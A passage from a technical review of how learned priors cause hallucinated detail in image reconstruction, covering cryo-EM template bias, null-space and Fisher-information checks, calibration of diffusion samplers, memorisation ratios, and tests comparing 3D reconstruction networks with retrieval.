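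Mao and colleagues argue that noise that happens to fit one measure of similarity will not also fit a sufficiently different one. In a further test, they used the HIV template to pick simulated influenza proteins. At signal-to-noise ratios down to 0.002, the final averages showed the influenza protein, not the template. These tests are evidence that a later processing step can remove the bias from picking, but they didn't use the disputed HIV images, so they can't show that those images contained the HIV protein.

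Other groups' structures provided more direct evidence against the cage-like shape. Bob Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that three papers published in late October 2013 found similar shapes that contradicted the central cavity, and that some scientists called for a retraction. *Cryo-EM Structure of Full-length HIV-1 Env* (Pan, Peng and colleagues, 2020) later found that the full-length protein closely matched the newer structures. This evidence is strong, but it doesn't establish that template bias caused the error.

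### Picking particles from pure noise

Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, re-examined whether bias from picking survives later processing. They searched 1,000 simulated images of pure noise using 20 views of a ribosome and kept 200,000 patches that matched at least one view well. They then sorted and averaged the patches with RELION, a standard cryo-EM program, starting from random values instead of a template. The averages still closely resembled the ribosome views. The same happened with views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase.

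This result conflicts with that of Mao and colleagues, whose template disappeared. The two tests used different software, and each average in the newer test used about four times as many images per pixel. The larger number of images may explain the difference, since Balanov and colleagues calculate that the averages get closer to the templates as the number of images per pixel grows.

They also prove that, with enough patches and a high enough threshold for a match, the averages become scaled copies of the templates. This makes the threshold hard to choose, because a higher one accepts fewer false particles, but those it accepts resemble the template more closely.

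The bias can persist when real particles are present. In another simulation, each image contained 200 views of beta-galactosidase at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/25. The software picked about 350 patches per image, so at least 150 were false or duplicates. The 3D reconstruction had a correlation of 0.51 with the true structure when the software used the correct templates, but only 0.33 when it used ribosome templates. The reconstruction from ribosome templates was a hybrid of the two molecules.

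Neural networks can also introduce bias at this stage. Balanov and colleagues ran Topaz, a widely used picking network, on pure noise without retraining it. The average of its picks showed a faint circular shape, while the average of randomly chosen patches approached zero. Possible remedies include blurring the templates so they can't contribute fine detail, using statistics to limit the expected share of false picks, and picking without templates.

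### Two halves with the same template

The standard safeguard in cryo-EM is to split the images into two halves and reconstruct each half separately. Fourier shell correlation then measures how well the two reconstructions agree at each level of detail. The finest level at which they still agree is the reported resolution.

Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, explain that repeated alignment can reinforce noise in the reconstruction and give a false impression of its resolution. Splitting the data into independent halves addresses this overfitting because the reinforced noise should not agree between them. Chen and colleagues also observed that researchers were reluctant to use the two main methods of avoiding the problem because those methods gave lower resolution estimates.

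This comparison fails when both averages use the same template. In the example above, an average of the best 1,000 out of a million noise images has a correlation of about 0.68 with the template. A second average, made from a different million, would have the same correlation with the template and therefore a correlation of about 0.68² = 0.46 with the first, although neither contains any signal.

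Balanov and colleagues confirmed this by splitting pure noise into two halves and picking 100,000 patches from each. The two 3D reconstructions agreed strongly when the patches were picked by template matching, less strongly when they were picked by Topaz, and hardly at all when they were picked at random. The researchers note that this fits what *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* (Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues, 2022) had observed earlier, that systematic errors can mislead the comparison between halves. The comparison between the two halves of the black-hole simulations had the same limitation.

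### Leaving out part of the template

Another test is to remove a known part of the molecule from the template before the search. If the images contain only noise, that region should average to nothing, because the noise was selected to match a template without that part. If the part reappears in the reconstruction, the information came from the images.

In *Improved cryo-EM reconstruction of sub-50 kDa complexes using 2D template matching*, Zhang, Grant and Grigorieff (2026) applied this test to a protein kinase, an enzyme of about 43 kilodaltons (kDa), which is small for cryo-EM. An earlier reconstruction from 74,413 particles had failed to resolve the pocket where the enzyme holds ATP, the small molecule that supplies it with energy. To make the new template, they took an X-ray structure of the enzyme and deleted the ATP, two manganese ions and six amino acids. Strict selection left 7,353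 particles.

All the deleted parts reappeared, though not at full strength. The ATP had a Q-score of 0.60 and the six deleted amino acids scored between 0.51 and 0.63, on a scale where about 0.5 means that amino acid side chains are visible and 1 means that individual atoms are. When the researchers fitted the complete X-ray structure to the reconstruction, the ATP appeared at 61% of full strength and the deleted amino acids at 72% on average, compared with 96% for a group that had remained in the template.

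To measure the remaining bias, Zhang and colleagues compared reconstructions made with the complete and the incomplete template, using the total density in the deleted region:

bias = (density with complete template − density with incomplete template) / density with complete template

A value of 0% means that the images restore all the density in the region when the template omits it, and 100% means that the region is empty unless the template includes it. The results ranged from 46% to 53% across selection settings, so about half of the density in the region depended on the template including that region. Not all of this density was necessarily copied from the template, because a smaller template also makes the alignment less accurate.

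Loosening the threshold raised the number of particles to 13,669 but made the deleted parts less clear, probably because more of the particles were false. Some false matches are unavoidable because the best match score in pure noise rises with the number of positions and orientations tried. For N independent attempts, it is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or 5.7 for ten million attempts. The software can align a molecule reliably only if the molecule matches the template better than this. On this basis, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method could work for molecules as small as 14.8 kDa under conventional imaging conditions.

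A second template, taken from a structure predicted by AlphaFold3, also left out the ATP and its surroundings. The ATP reappeared, slightly less clearly than with the X-ray template. But in the parts that each template included, each reconstruction reproduced its own template's side chains, even where the two templates differed. Recovering the ATP therefore did not guarantee that the other details came from the images.

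To test the whole protein, the researchers made 36 templates, each missing a different set of about ten amino acids, and ran a separate search with each. They assembled a map by taking from each search only the region its template lacked. This map agreed with the X-ray structure to a resolution of about 3.5 Å, although some regions were weak or fragmented. The original reconstruction had a nominal resolution of 2.6 Å, but Zhang and colleagues consider that figure unreliable because both halves of the reconstruction used the same template.

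## Checks on a single reconstruction

The cryo-EM researchers tested for template bias by repeating the whole search with a changed template. A radiologist or astronomer with one finished image usually needs a quicker check. Some checks need only the measurement and the forward model, while others need the prior, the training set or even the true image.

### Does the image fit the measurement?

To check data consistency, the user applies the forward model A to the reconstruction and subtracts the result from the measurement. As in the black-hole tests, χ² is the average squared difference, in units of the noise. A value well above 1 means the image is inconsistent with the measurement, and a value well below 1 suggests overfitting to noise.

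Because χ² is an average, it can hide a local error. For a true image and 10,000 independent readings, χ² typically varies around 1 by √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. A false detail that shifts ten readings by five times the noise adds 10 × 25/10,000 = 0.025 to χ², which is easy to miss. Those ten differences would stand out individually, so users should inspect the individual differences as well as χ².

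*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) turns the comparison into a formal test. The researchers used the likelihood to build a 95% confidence set of images and classed any reconstruction outside it as a hallucination. The failure rate was highest for a separately trained diffusion prior with five corrections towards the measurement per denoising step, and it was lower with ten.

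More corrections don't help with errors in the null space. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *HalluGen* by adding false details to reconstructions of brain MRI scans. They call a false detail extrinsic if it agrees with the measurement and intrinsic if it contradicts it. The table gives the mean squared errors in the altered regions.

| Region | Error in the measurement | Error in the image |
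|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic false detail | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic false detail | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic details fitted the measurement better than the ordinary reconstructions did, although their image error was nearly twice as large. The wrong black-hole images of the double source had also passed this check of fit to the measurement.

### Separating the measured part from the rest

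If the forward model is linear, anyone who knows it can split an image x into two parts:

measured part = A⁺A x

null part = x − A⁺A x

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns a measurement into the smallest-norm image that best fits it. When A averages four pixels, the block 10, 20, 30, 40 gives 25, and A⁺ turns this into the measured part, 25, 25, 25, 25. Subtracting the measured part from the original block leaves the null part, −15, −5, 5, 15.

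*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to define two hallucination maps. The measurement-space map subtracts A⁺y from the measured part of the reconstruction. It doesn't require the true image and is in effect a data-consistency check shown as an image. Differences in this map can come from noise as well as from the prior.

The null-space map is the reconstruction's null part minus the true image's null part. Suppose a method returns 40, 30, 20, 10 for the block above. The average is correct, so without noise the measurement-space map is zero everywhere. The reconstruction's null part is 15, 5, −5, −15, and subtracting the true null part gives 30, 10, −10, −30. The map is set to zero wherever the method added nothing to the measured part. Users can also count components with very small singular values as part of the null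 space.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the null-space map on simulated MRI scans that recorded a third of the frequency data. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and tested it on 69 images from adults and 69 from children. They compared it with the deep image prior and a conventional method that penalises abrupt changes in brightness. On the adult images, the U-Net had the smallest null-space errors and recovered fine structures that the other methods smoothed away. On the children's images, its null-space errors were about as large as those of the other methods, and its reconstructions contained false structures. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so age alone may not explain the decline.

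The maps also separated errors due to the prior from other errors. The researchers had added phase errors to the test measurements to imitate an imperfect forward model. All three methods produced one distinct false structure that appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the processed null-space map. To mark the most important regions, the researchers smoothed each map, kept the top 5% of its values and discarded very small patches. Because this threshold is relative, it can mark regions even in a good reconstruction.

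The null-space map requires the true image, so it can only be used in tests during development. If the software allowed it, a radiologist could still compute the null part of a patient's reconstruction. This would show what the method had added to the measurement, but not whether the addition was correct. The calculation is simple for MRI with one receiver coil, where it mostly means removing the recorded frequencies, but it can be very computationally demanding for other large forward models.

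### Do repeated reconstructions agree?

A method that samples from the posterior can produce many reconstructions of the same measurement. Their standard deviation at each pixel gives a map of the spread. In *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, the spread is larger along scan lines that the probe skipped.

*Multi-Source Static CT with Adaptive Fluence Modulation to Minimize Hallucinations* (2025) uses such a map to estimate the size and position of hallucinations. This works only if the samples disagree about the false detail, because a detail that appears in all of them adds nothing to the spread. The ultrasound researchers warn that, in regions without measurements, samples vary only as far as the learned distribution allows and may omit valid alternatives. The feasible-set diameter does not depend on the reconstruction model, but it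 needs a dataset that contains the alternatives. A large spread can also mislead, as in the seismic test where samples matched different stored maps.

#### Testing the error bars

Judging whether a method's spread is trustworthy requires many cases with known true images. The usual test is coverage, the share of cases in which a reported interval contains the true value. In *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), the nominal 95% intervals contained only 73.6% of the true pixel values. Adjusting the intervals using 54 other cases raised coverage to 91.9%.

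Imaging methods are often overconfident. In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) tested five methods, from older statistical models to a diffusion model. They found that the reported probabilities were broadly right in a few cases but generally unreliable.

Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, found that diffusion models for MRI, wave scattering and fluid flow were overconfident. They measured this with the Mira score, which is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. Their models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and further ordinary training didn't help.

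Their remedy adds a coverage penalty to the training loss. For each training measurement, the method chooses a reference image and computes the share of samples that are closer to it than the true image is. If the samples come from the correct posterior, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The penalty measures how far the shares depart from this pattern across many reference images.

With the penalty, the Mira scores for all three problems came within the range expected of a calibrated model, and the spread of the samples grew by 15% to 58%. The average reconstruction was as accurate as before for scattering and fluid flow, but its accuracy fell by 0.8 dB for MRI. The MRI result also depended on the number of denoising steps. Remy and colleagues trained with 20 steps, and with 100 or 500 steps the corrected model scored worse than the uncorrected one. A calibration result therefore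 applies only to the combination of model and sampling settings tested.

Good coverage doesn't show that a method uses the measurement. If a pixel's true brightness varies from case to case with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a method that ignores every reading and always reports 0 ± 1 has perfect coverage. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) makes this point about methods that return only the prior. Errors can also cancel between kinds of measurement. Intervals that should contain the truth half the time might do so in 70% of cases for one kind and 30% for another, which still averages 50%. Remy and colleagues prevent this by using different reference images for different groups of measurements.

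Conformal calibration uses held-out images to set bounds with a chosen average coverage. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) uses it to bound the quality of an MRI reconstruction. Average coverage was very close to the intended 95% for scans 2 to 16 times faster than normal. However, the guarantee holds only on average and for patients who resemble those in the held-out images.

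#### Errors of the sampler and errors of the prior

A method's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a study of filling in the readings of dead regions in a particle detector, found that one diffusion method was competitive on accuracy but overconfident. *PosteriorBench* (2026) likewise reports that a method can match the observations and still misrepresent the uncertainty.

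The sampling method is one possible cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion methods on an artificial problem with 16 unknowns and 14 measurements, for which the correct posterior could be calculated. That posterior had two separate clusters of solutions. Some methods missed the weaker cluster entirely, and some bunched their samples into a small part of the correct range.

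Qiu and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't require the true image. It uses the slope of the log posterior, which is how quickly an image's log probability changes as its pixels change. The diffusion model supplies the prior's contribution to this slope, and the likelihood contributes Aᵀ(y − Ax)/g², where g is the noise level. Samples from a posterior satisfy an identity involving its slope, and the score measures how far a method's samples deviate from that identity. But this posterior includes the learned prior, so a method that samples from it accurately would score well even if the prior were wrong.

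### Comparing the information in the data and the prior

A small spread at a pixel can come from a precise reading or from a narrow prior. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, distinguish the two by calculating how strongly each constrains the pixel. Their measure is the Fisher information, the curvature of the log probability:

measurement information at pixel i = −∂² log p(y | x)/∂xᵢ²

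prior information at pixel i = −∂² log p(x)/∂xᵢ²

score = prior information − measurement information

A positive score means the prior dominates. In the one-pixel example with the narrow prior, the training images had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise was 0.2. The prior information is 1/0.1² = 100 and the measurement information is 1/0.2² = 25, so the score is 100 − 25 = 75. The measurement supplies 25/125 = 0.2 of the total information, which is also the reading's weight in the estimate. With the wide prior, the prior information is 1 and the score is 1 − 25 = −24.

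For an image of n pixels, the full matrix of second derivatives H has n² entries, too many to calculate for a large image. The score needs only the n entries on the diagonal. To estimate them, the method fills a vector z at random with values of 1 and −1, calculates Hz and multiplies the result by z, pixel by pixel. For pixel i this gives

zᵢ(Hᵢ₁z₁ + Hᵢ₂z₂ + ... + Hᵢₙzₙ)

Because zᵢ² is always 1, the term with Hᵢᵢ stays the same in every draw, while the others average to zero over many draws. Software can calculate Hz without building H. For a small galaxy image on a laptop, this took about 1 millisecond for the measurement and 260 milliseconds for the prior.

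#### A galaxy with half its data missing

Sampson and Melchior trained a diffusion model on about 600,000 galaxy images, then reconstructed a galaxy after deleting the right half of its data. The score showed that the measurement dominated on the left and the prior dominated on most of the right. With the complete data, the measurement dominated the bright centre and the prior dominated the faint outskirts. A pixel with a positive score can still be correct. The training galaxies were mostly small, so the prior's nearly black outskirts were probably accurate.

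In the deleted half, the score was much closer to zero near the galaxy's centre than in the outskirts, because the prior was less certain near the centre. This is a weakness, since the prior alone determined both regions. Dividing the prior information by the total, instead of subtracting, would give 100% for the whole deleted half.

Using only the diagonal also assumes that the measurement constrains pixels more or less separately. Suppose an instrument reads the average of four pixels with a noise of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 10 for each pixel. The measurement information is 1/16 = 0.0625 per pixel and the prior information is 0.01, so all four pixels count as dominated by the data under the score. But adding the pattern −15, −5, 5, 15 to the pixels wouldn't change the reading, because the pattern averages to zero. In MRI with one receiver coil, every pixel contributes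 equally to each recorded frequency, so the measurement information is the same at every pixel and can't be used to locate the unmeasured details.

The comparison also requires a forward model and a prior that software can differentiate. Sampson and Melchior caution that the prior must be accurate, because differentiating the learned model amplifies its errors.

### Searching for the nearest training image

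The checks so far don't reveal whether a model has copied a particular training image. A search for copies needs access to the training set, which a hospital using commercial software may not have. Siahkoohi and Sabeddu used this ratio in their seismic test:

r = d₁ / average of d₂ to dₖ

Here d₁ is the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training image, and d₂ to dₖ are the distances to the next nearest. A reconstruction counted as a copy if its ratio was below 0.5. If the nearest image is at a distance of 2 and the others average 10, the ratio is 0.2. The seismic model's most extreme copies had ratios of about 0.01 when it generated images without a measurement, and roughly 0.2 to 0.34 when it reconstructed them from one.

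The distance to the nearest training image would be misleading on its own, because a picture of plain sky is close to many training pictures of sky without being a copy of any. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the ratio is small only if one training image is much closer than the rest.

The ratio can detect errors that data consistency misses. In the two-pixel example of a slightly blurred memorised prior, the reconstruction (0.299, 0.89) fitted the reading almost perfectly, although the true second pixel was 0.1. The reconstruction is 0.10 from the stored image (0.2, 0.9) and an average of 0.85 from the other two, so the ratio is 0.12, a clear sign of copying.

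The threshold of 0.5 is a convention. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the two nearest images and a threshold of one third, as Bonnaire and colleagues did. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorisation has no single operational definition, which makes it hard to choose comparable thresholds for different models.

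The number of neighbours matters when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose two identical training images are at a distance of 2 from the reconstruction and all others are at about 10. The ratio of the two nearest distances is 1, so the check misses the copy. With 50 neighbours, the ratio is about 0.2.

Pixel distances are easy to interpret, but moving or rotating a copy slightly can make them large. Distances between neural network features are less sensitive to such changes, but they may be small for two different pictures of the same kind of object. In *Smoothing the Score Function*, the pixel ratio didn't distinguish between models on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the researchers used pixel distances to find candidates and then compared the candidates' features.

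A reconstruction with a low ratio may still be correct, because the object may resemble the training image, for example if the same patient had an earlier scan in the training set. A reconstruction with false details can also have a normal ratio. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image, so copying it from a training scan would hardly change the distances. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) describes "reconstructive memory", in which a model reassembles objects and backgrounds from training images without matching any one image pixel by pixel. A model with a narrow training set can also impose typical features of that set without copying at all.

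### Training a network to find false details

A neural network could learn to detect hallucinations, but it would need labelled examples, and people often disagree on the labels. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues had two experts mark hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

HalluGen avoids manual labelling by producing false details at known positions. It modifies DPS, the sampling method from the seismic test. It creates an intrinsic hallucination by choosing a patch and reversing the correction that pulls it towards the measurement. For an extrinsic hallucination, it keeps that correction but also pushes the patch away from the true image. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary DPS reconstructions were right 50.5%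 of the time.

HalluGen's developers applied it to 1,450 brain images and trained a detector that takes a reconstruction and its measurement as input. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated image higher than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Artificial intrinsic hallucinations | 0.91 |
| Artificial extrinsic hallucinations | 0.77 |
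| Outputs of three real restoration networks | 0.73 |

An AUC of 0.73 is useful for choosing which images to inspect first, but too low to clear an image as safe. People labelled the real outputs by hand, so the labels may contain errors. Common image-quality scores did worse, even though they use the true image. LPIPS, a popular perceptual measure, had an AUC of 0.51 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.50 for extrinsic ones.

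The detector also has a limit that better training can't remove. If two patients produce the same measurement and the method shows a cyst in both, the detector receives identical inputs and must give the same answer, even if only one patient has the cyst. It can judge extrinsic details only by how likely they are given its own training set, so it may flag a real but rare feature.

### Making the sampler more cautious

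Jin and colleagues try to prevent hallucinations instead of detecting them. Their Robust Prior Update (RPU) changes only the denoising step in DPS, where they located the problem. Normally, the denoiser calculates a change to the current picture. RPU first moves the picture a short distance in the opposite direction, calculates the denoiser's change from there, and applies that change to the picture as it was before the move. The correction towards the measurement follows the same rule as in DPS.

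For each of 1,000 images per task, two or three readers compared the RPU and DPS reconstructions with the true image. The last three columns count the images for which a majority preferred RPU, a majority preferred DPS, or neither method had a majority.

| Task | DPS (dB) | RPU (dB) | RPU preferred | DPS preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, box missing | 19.72 | 20.40 | 102 | 10 | 888 |
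| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 | 17.84 | 25 | 4 | 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 | 18.69 | 23 | 5 | 972 |
| ImageNet, box missing | 21.00 | 21.06 | 20 | 16 | 964 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur | 20.41 | 20.51 | 8 | 3 | 989 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 19.80 | 19.95 | 5 | 6 | 989 |

The clearest improvement, 0.68 dB or about 15% less squared error, was for faces with a missing box, where the prior has the most to fill in. Without the true image for comparison, readers preferred RPU for 68 of these faces and DPS for 6. Jin and colleagues report this as 91.9% of the cases with a preference, but readers had a preference for only 7.4% of all the images. On ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, the preferences could easily be due to chance.

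FID, a score of overall realism, got worse in all six tasks. This fits the researchers' observation that RPU's images can look slightly smoother while staying closer to the original. RPU doesn't mark which details remain unsupported, so its output needs the same checks as any other reconstruction.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data consistency | Measurement, forward model, noise level | Details that contradict the measurement | Errors in the null space |
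| Measurement-space map | Measurement, linear forward model | Where the measured part departs from the data | Errors in the null space |
| Null-space map | Linear forward model, true image | Errors in the part the prior supplied | Errors in the measured part |
| Spread map | Many samples, plus a calibration study | Details on which the samples disagree | False details shared by all samples |
| Fisher information | Differentiable forward model and prior | Pixels that the prior decides | Unmeasured patterns across several pixels |
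| Nearest-neighbour ratio | Training set | Near-copies of whole training images | Borrowed parts, effects of a narrow training set |
| Trained detector | Measurement, labelled or artificial examples | False details like those in its training | Many details that fit the measurement |

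## Tests of the whole method

One reconstruction can't show what the method would have produced from a different object. Suppose a method draws the same cyst in every patient's image, and such cysts barely affect the scanner's measurements. If a patient has that cyst, the image is correct and fits the measurements. The fault appears only when someone runs the method on a patient known to have no cyst.

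### When a convincing picture counts as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa turn this idea into a ratio. They compare how often a convincing output appears when the method works and when it doesn't:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing | works) / P(convincing | does not work)

A reconstruction method works if its output carries information about the target that came from the measurement. By Bayes' rule, a convincing output multiplies the odds that the method works by the probability of such an output if the method works, divided by its probability if the method doesn't. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, however good the output looks.

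This example uses illustrative figures, not measurements, for pictures reconstructed from brain scans. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones, because a diffusion model generates both. A genuine reconstruction is then only about 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a spurious one (0.95/0.90). Now suppose the test is to pick the true image from 100 candidates using the reconstruction, and that this succeeds for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones. A genuine reconstruction is 90 times as likely to pass this test. If a reconstruction had a 10% chance of being genuine before testing, a realistic look raises that to 10.5%, while a correct identification raises it to 91%.

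The ratio of 90 depends on the other 99 candidates. If five of the 100 show a giraffe, a method that recovers only "giraffe" picks the right one 20% of the time, and the ratio falls to 4.5. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend using candidates from the same category.

Sharpening the output adds no evidence because it happens after the measurement. Processing the recorded data cannot increase the information they contain about the object (the data-processing inequality). Better processing can lose less of that information or make it easier to see.

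Choosing the best of many runs weakens the evidence. If a spurious output looks convincing with probability γ, the best of m independent runs does so with probability 1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ. For example, if γ is 2% and a genuine output looks convincing 90% of the time, a genuine output is 45 times as likely to look convincing as a spurious one. With 20 spurious runs, the chance of at least one convincing output rises to 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7 if the genuine method is run only once. Giving the genuine method 20 runs too would raise the ratio to 3 at most. After 35 runs, a spurious method is more likely than not to have produced a convincing output.

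Leakage has a similar effect. If a fraction λ of the test cases has leaked into training, and a spurious method looks convincing on those cases with probability r, its overall probability of looking convincing is (1 − λ)γ + λr. With a tenth of the cases leaked and r at 90%, this probability rises from 2% to 10.8%, and the ratio drops from 45 to 8.3. Researchers can correct for the number of runs if they know it, but correcting for leakage requires new test data.

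A large gallery of successful reconstructions is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because outputs from the same model tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between outputs is 0.1, 100 successes provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and 1,000 provide about as much as ten.

#### Objections to this account

Some researchers already measure the chance level, for example by shuffling the data. Kamitani and Shirakawa support this practice, but warn that the control often covers only part of the procedure. If the researchers chose the best of five pictures for the real data, they must also choose the best of five for the shuffled data, or the control will not account for the effect of choosing.

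Another objection is that convincing outputs will become more reliable as models improve. The reply is that this happens only if training rewards accuracy about the object. A learned judge doesn't solve the problem if it is given only the output and takes part in training, because the generator then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. A further objection is that all this is just Bayes' rule. The reply is that the mathematics is old, and the contribution is to locate the problem in the denominator of the ratio and explain how to measure it.

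They also concede that a harder test can make genuine methods fail more often, which lowers the numerator of the ratio, and that a clean control may be impossible to build. They also acknowledge that the ratio depends on the kind of failure considered, as the giraffe example shows, so a single number isn't enough to establish that a method works in general.

Measuring a small probability also takes many control runs. If none of n independent control runs looks convincing, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs.

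### Five tests and what would count against a method

Researchers should first fix the score, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which output to show. They can then run the following tests under the same rules:

1. Give the method noise, a blank measurement, or the measurement of a different object. This exposes content that comes from the prior, a template or the selection of outputs. It counts against the method if the output matches the supposed target almost as well as before, or if noise gives error bars as small as real data do.
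2. Leave a whole category out of training and test the method on it. For comparison, leave out the same number of other images. This exposes a narrow training set. It counts against the method if the outputs turn into familiar categories, as they did for the left-out clusters in brain decoding. The cryo-EM test that left out part of the template follows the same logic.
3. Insert a feature that the training images lack into a known image, simulate the measurement and reconstruct the image with and without the feature. This exposes a prior that is too strong, as well as details that move between images. It counts against the method if a feature with a clear effect on the measurement disappears, or if the feature appears in both results.
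4. Change the prior and keep everything else the same. This exposes content supplied by the training set. It counts against any feature that changes by more than its error bars, as the width of the black hole's ring did in Feng and colleagues' four-prior experiment. Training on disjoint halves of one collection is a weaker version of this test.
5. Compare the method with one that only retrieves the nearest training example. This exposes memorisation and test sets that resemble the training set too closely. It counts against the method if it scores no better than retrieval.

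Even a correct Bayesian method can produce realistic pictures in the first test, because when it receives no information it returns random samples from its prior. These samples should vary widely and match the target only by chance. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data, the fault was that choosing the best of five pictures still produced convincing matches. A blank measurement, unlike noise, can be informative. In CT, if nothing absorbed any X-rays, the scanner was empty, so the correct picture is empty too.

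The one-pixel example shows why the third test can reveal more than an ordinary test set. The narrow prior reduced a true brightness of 1 to 0.20. For a typical training image, which differs from the average by about 0.1, the same prior causes an error of only 0.08, which is smaller than the noise and which few people would notice.

### Inserting a lesion

In medical imaging, the inserted feature is usually a lesion, and the likelihood ratio measures how much seeing the lesion in a reconstruction should raise the odds that the patient has it. If a lesion appears in 90 of 100 reconstructions when it is present and in 5 of 100 when it is absent, the ratio is 18. If one patient in 100 has such a lesion, seeing it in a reconstruction raises the probability from 1% to about 15%. A method that draws the lesion in every patient has a ratio of only 1, but it would score 100 out of 100 in a test that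 used only images with inserted lesions.

In Iagaru and colleagues' MRI experiment, the ratio was close to 1 for the pineal cyst they had hidden in the null space. An ordinary cyst would also have changed the measurement.

The size of that change determines what a fair test can require of a method. In the two-component instrument from the first section, a lesion of size 1 in the second component changes the reading by 0.01. If the noise is also 0.01 and half the patients have the lesion, even the best possible decision rule is right only 69% of the time, a ratio of 2.2 right decisions to each wrong one. Averaging 36 scans cuts the noise to a sixth and raises the best possible accuracy to 99.9%. A method that misses the lesion in a single scan may therefore be doing as well as possible, though it would still be wrong to report confidently that there is no lesion, whereas missing it in the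 average of 36 scans would be a fault in the method.

A useful test varies the lesion's strength and reports how much the lesion changes the measurement, as a multiple of the noise level. It should include patients as well as lesions unlike those in the training set, since the network described earlier, which was trained on adult brains, produced false structures in children's scans. A simulated test can still be too easy, because the method uses exactly the same forward model that generated the simulated measurements.

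### 3D shapes from a single photograph

The best-known comparison with retrieval concerns networks that reconstruct a 3D object from one picture. A single view doesn't show the back of the object, so the network has to fill it in from what it learned in training. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) tested whether three leading networks of the time did more than recognise the object and return a typical shape.

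They used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in 55 classes, with 70% of the shapes for training and 20% for testing. They rendered each shape from five viewpoints and compared the networks with three baselines:

- **Clustering** sorted the training shapes into 500 groups. A classifier chose a group for each picture and returned its average shape.
- **Retrieval** used a network to find the training shape that best matched the picture, and returned it unchanged.
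- **The oracle** looked at the true shape and returned the most similar training shape. Nobody could use it in practice, but it shows how well perfect retrieval could do.

The score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. Retrieval had a higher mean and median IoU than all three networks and was the best practical method in 30 of the 55 classes. Even clustering beat two of the networks. The oracle scored much higher than every other method, so many test shapes closely resembled a shape in the training set. In this case, testing on an ordinary held-out set couldn't show whether a network was reconstructing shapes or recognising them.

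Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that the networks mainly performed recognition. They supported this with a statistical test that found no significant difference between the score distributions of the networks and the recognition baselines in most classes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with retrieval, because two methods can have similar scores and make different mistakes, and because the test used histograms with only 50 bins, which makes small differences hard to detect. The scores were also low. Half of the retrieved shapes had an IoU below 0.43, and the researchers show that even 0.59 allows large differences in shape.

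Part of the problem was that all objects of a class in ShapeNet have the same orientation, and the networks had to produce their shapes in that orientation, which favours recognising the class first. When the researchers instead required each shape in the orientation seen from the camera, retrieval lost more accuracy than two of the networks did. Retrieval was also harder in this setting because every view of an object counted as a separate shape.

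They then switched to a stricter measure, the F-score, which is roughly the share of the surface that is correct to within 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume. For chairs, the best network scored 0.27, retrieval 0.20 and the oracle 0.23. Because it beat the oracle, the network was probably doing more than returning a stored chair, although the oracle had chosen its shapes by IoU rather than F-score.

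#### What later work changed

In *3D Reconstruction of Novel Object Shapes from Single Images*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2020) applied the left-out-category test on a large scale. They trained a network called SDFNet on the 13 largest ShapeNet classes and tested it on the other 42. On pictures with varied lighting and backgrounds, its F-score was 0.42 for familiar classes and 0.31 for new ones. The network did substantially worse on new classes but did not fail completely.

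They also gave the network the true depth and orientation of the visible surface, to separate reading the picture from completing the shape. The table shows F-scores for the same kind of test views.

| How the network had to orient its shapes | Familiar classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed orientation for each class | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| As seen by an upright camera | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| As seen by a camera at any tilt | 0.53 | 0.52 |

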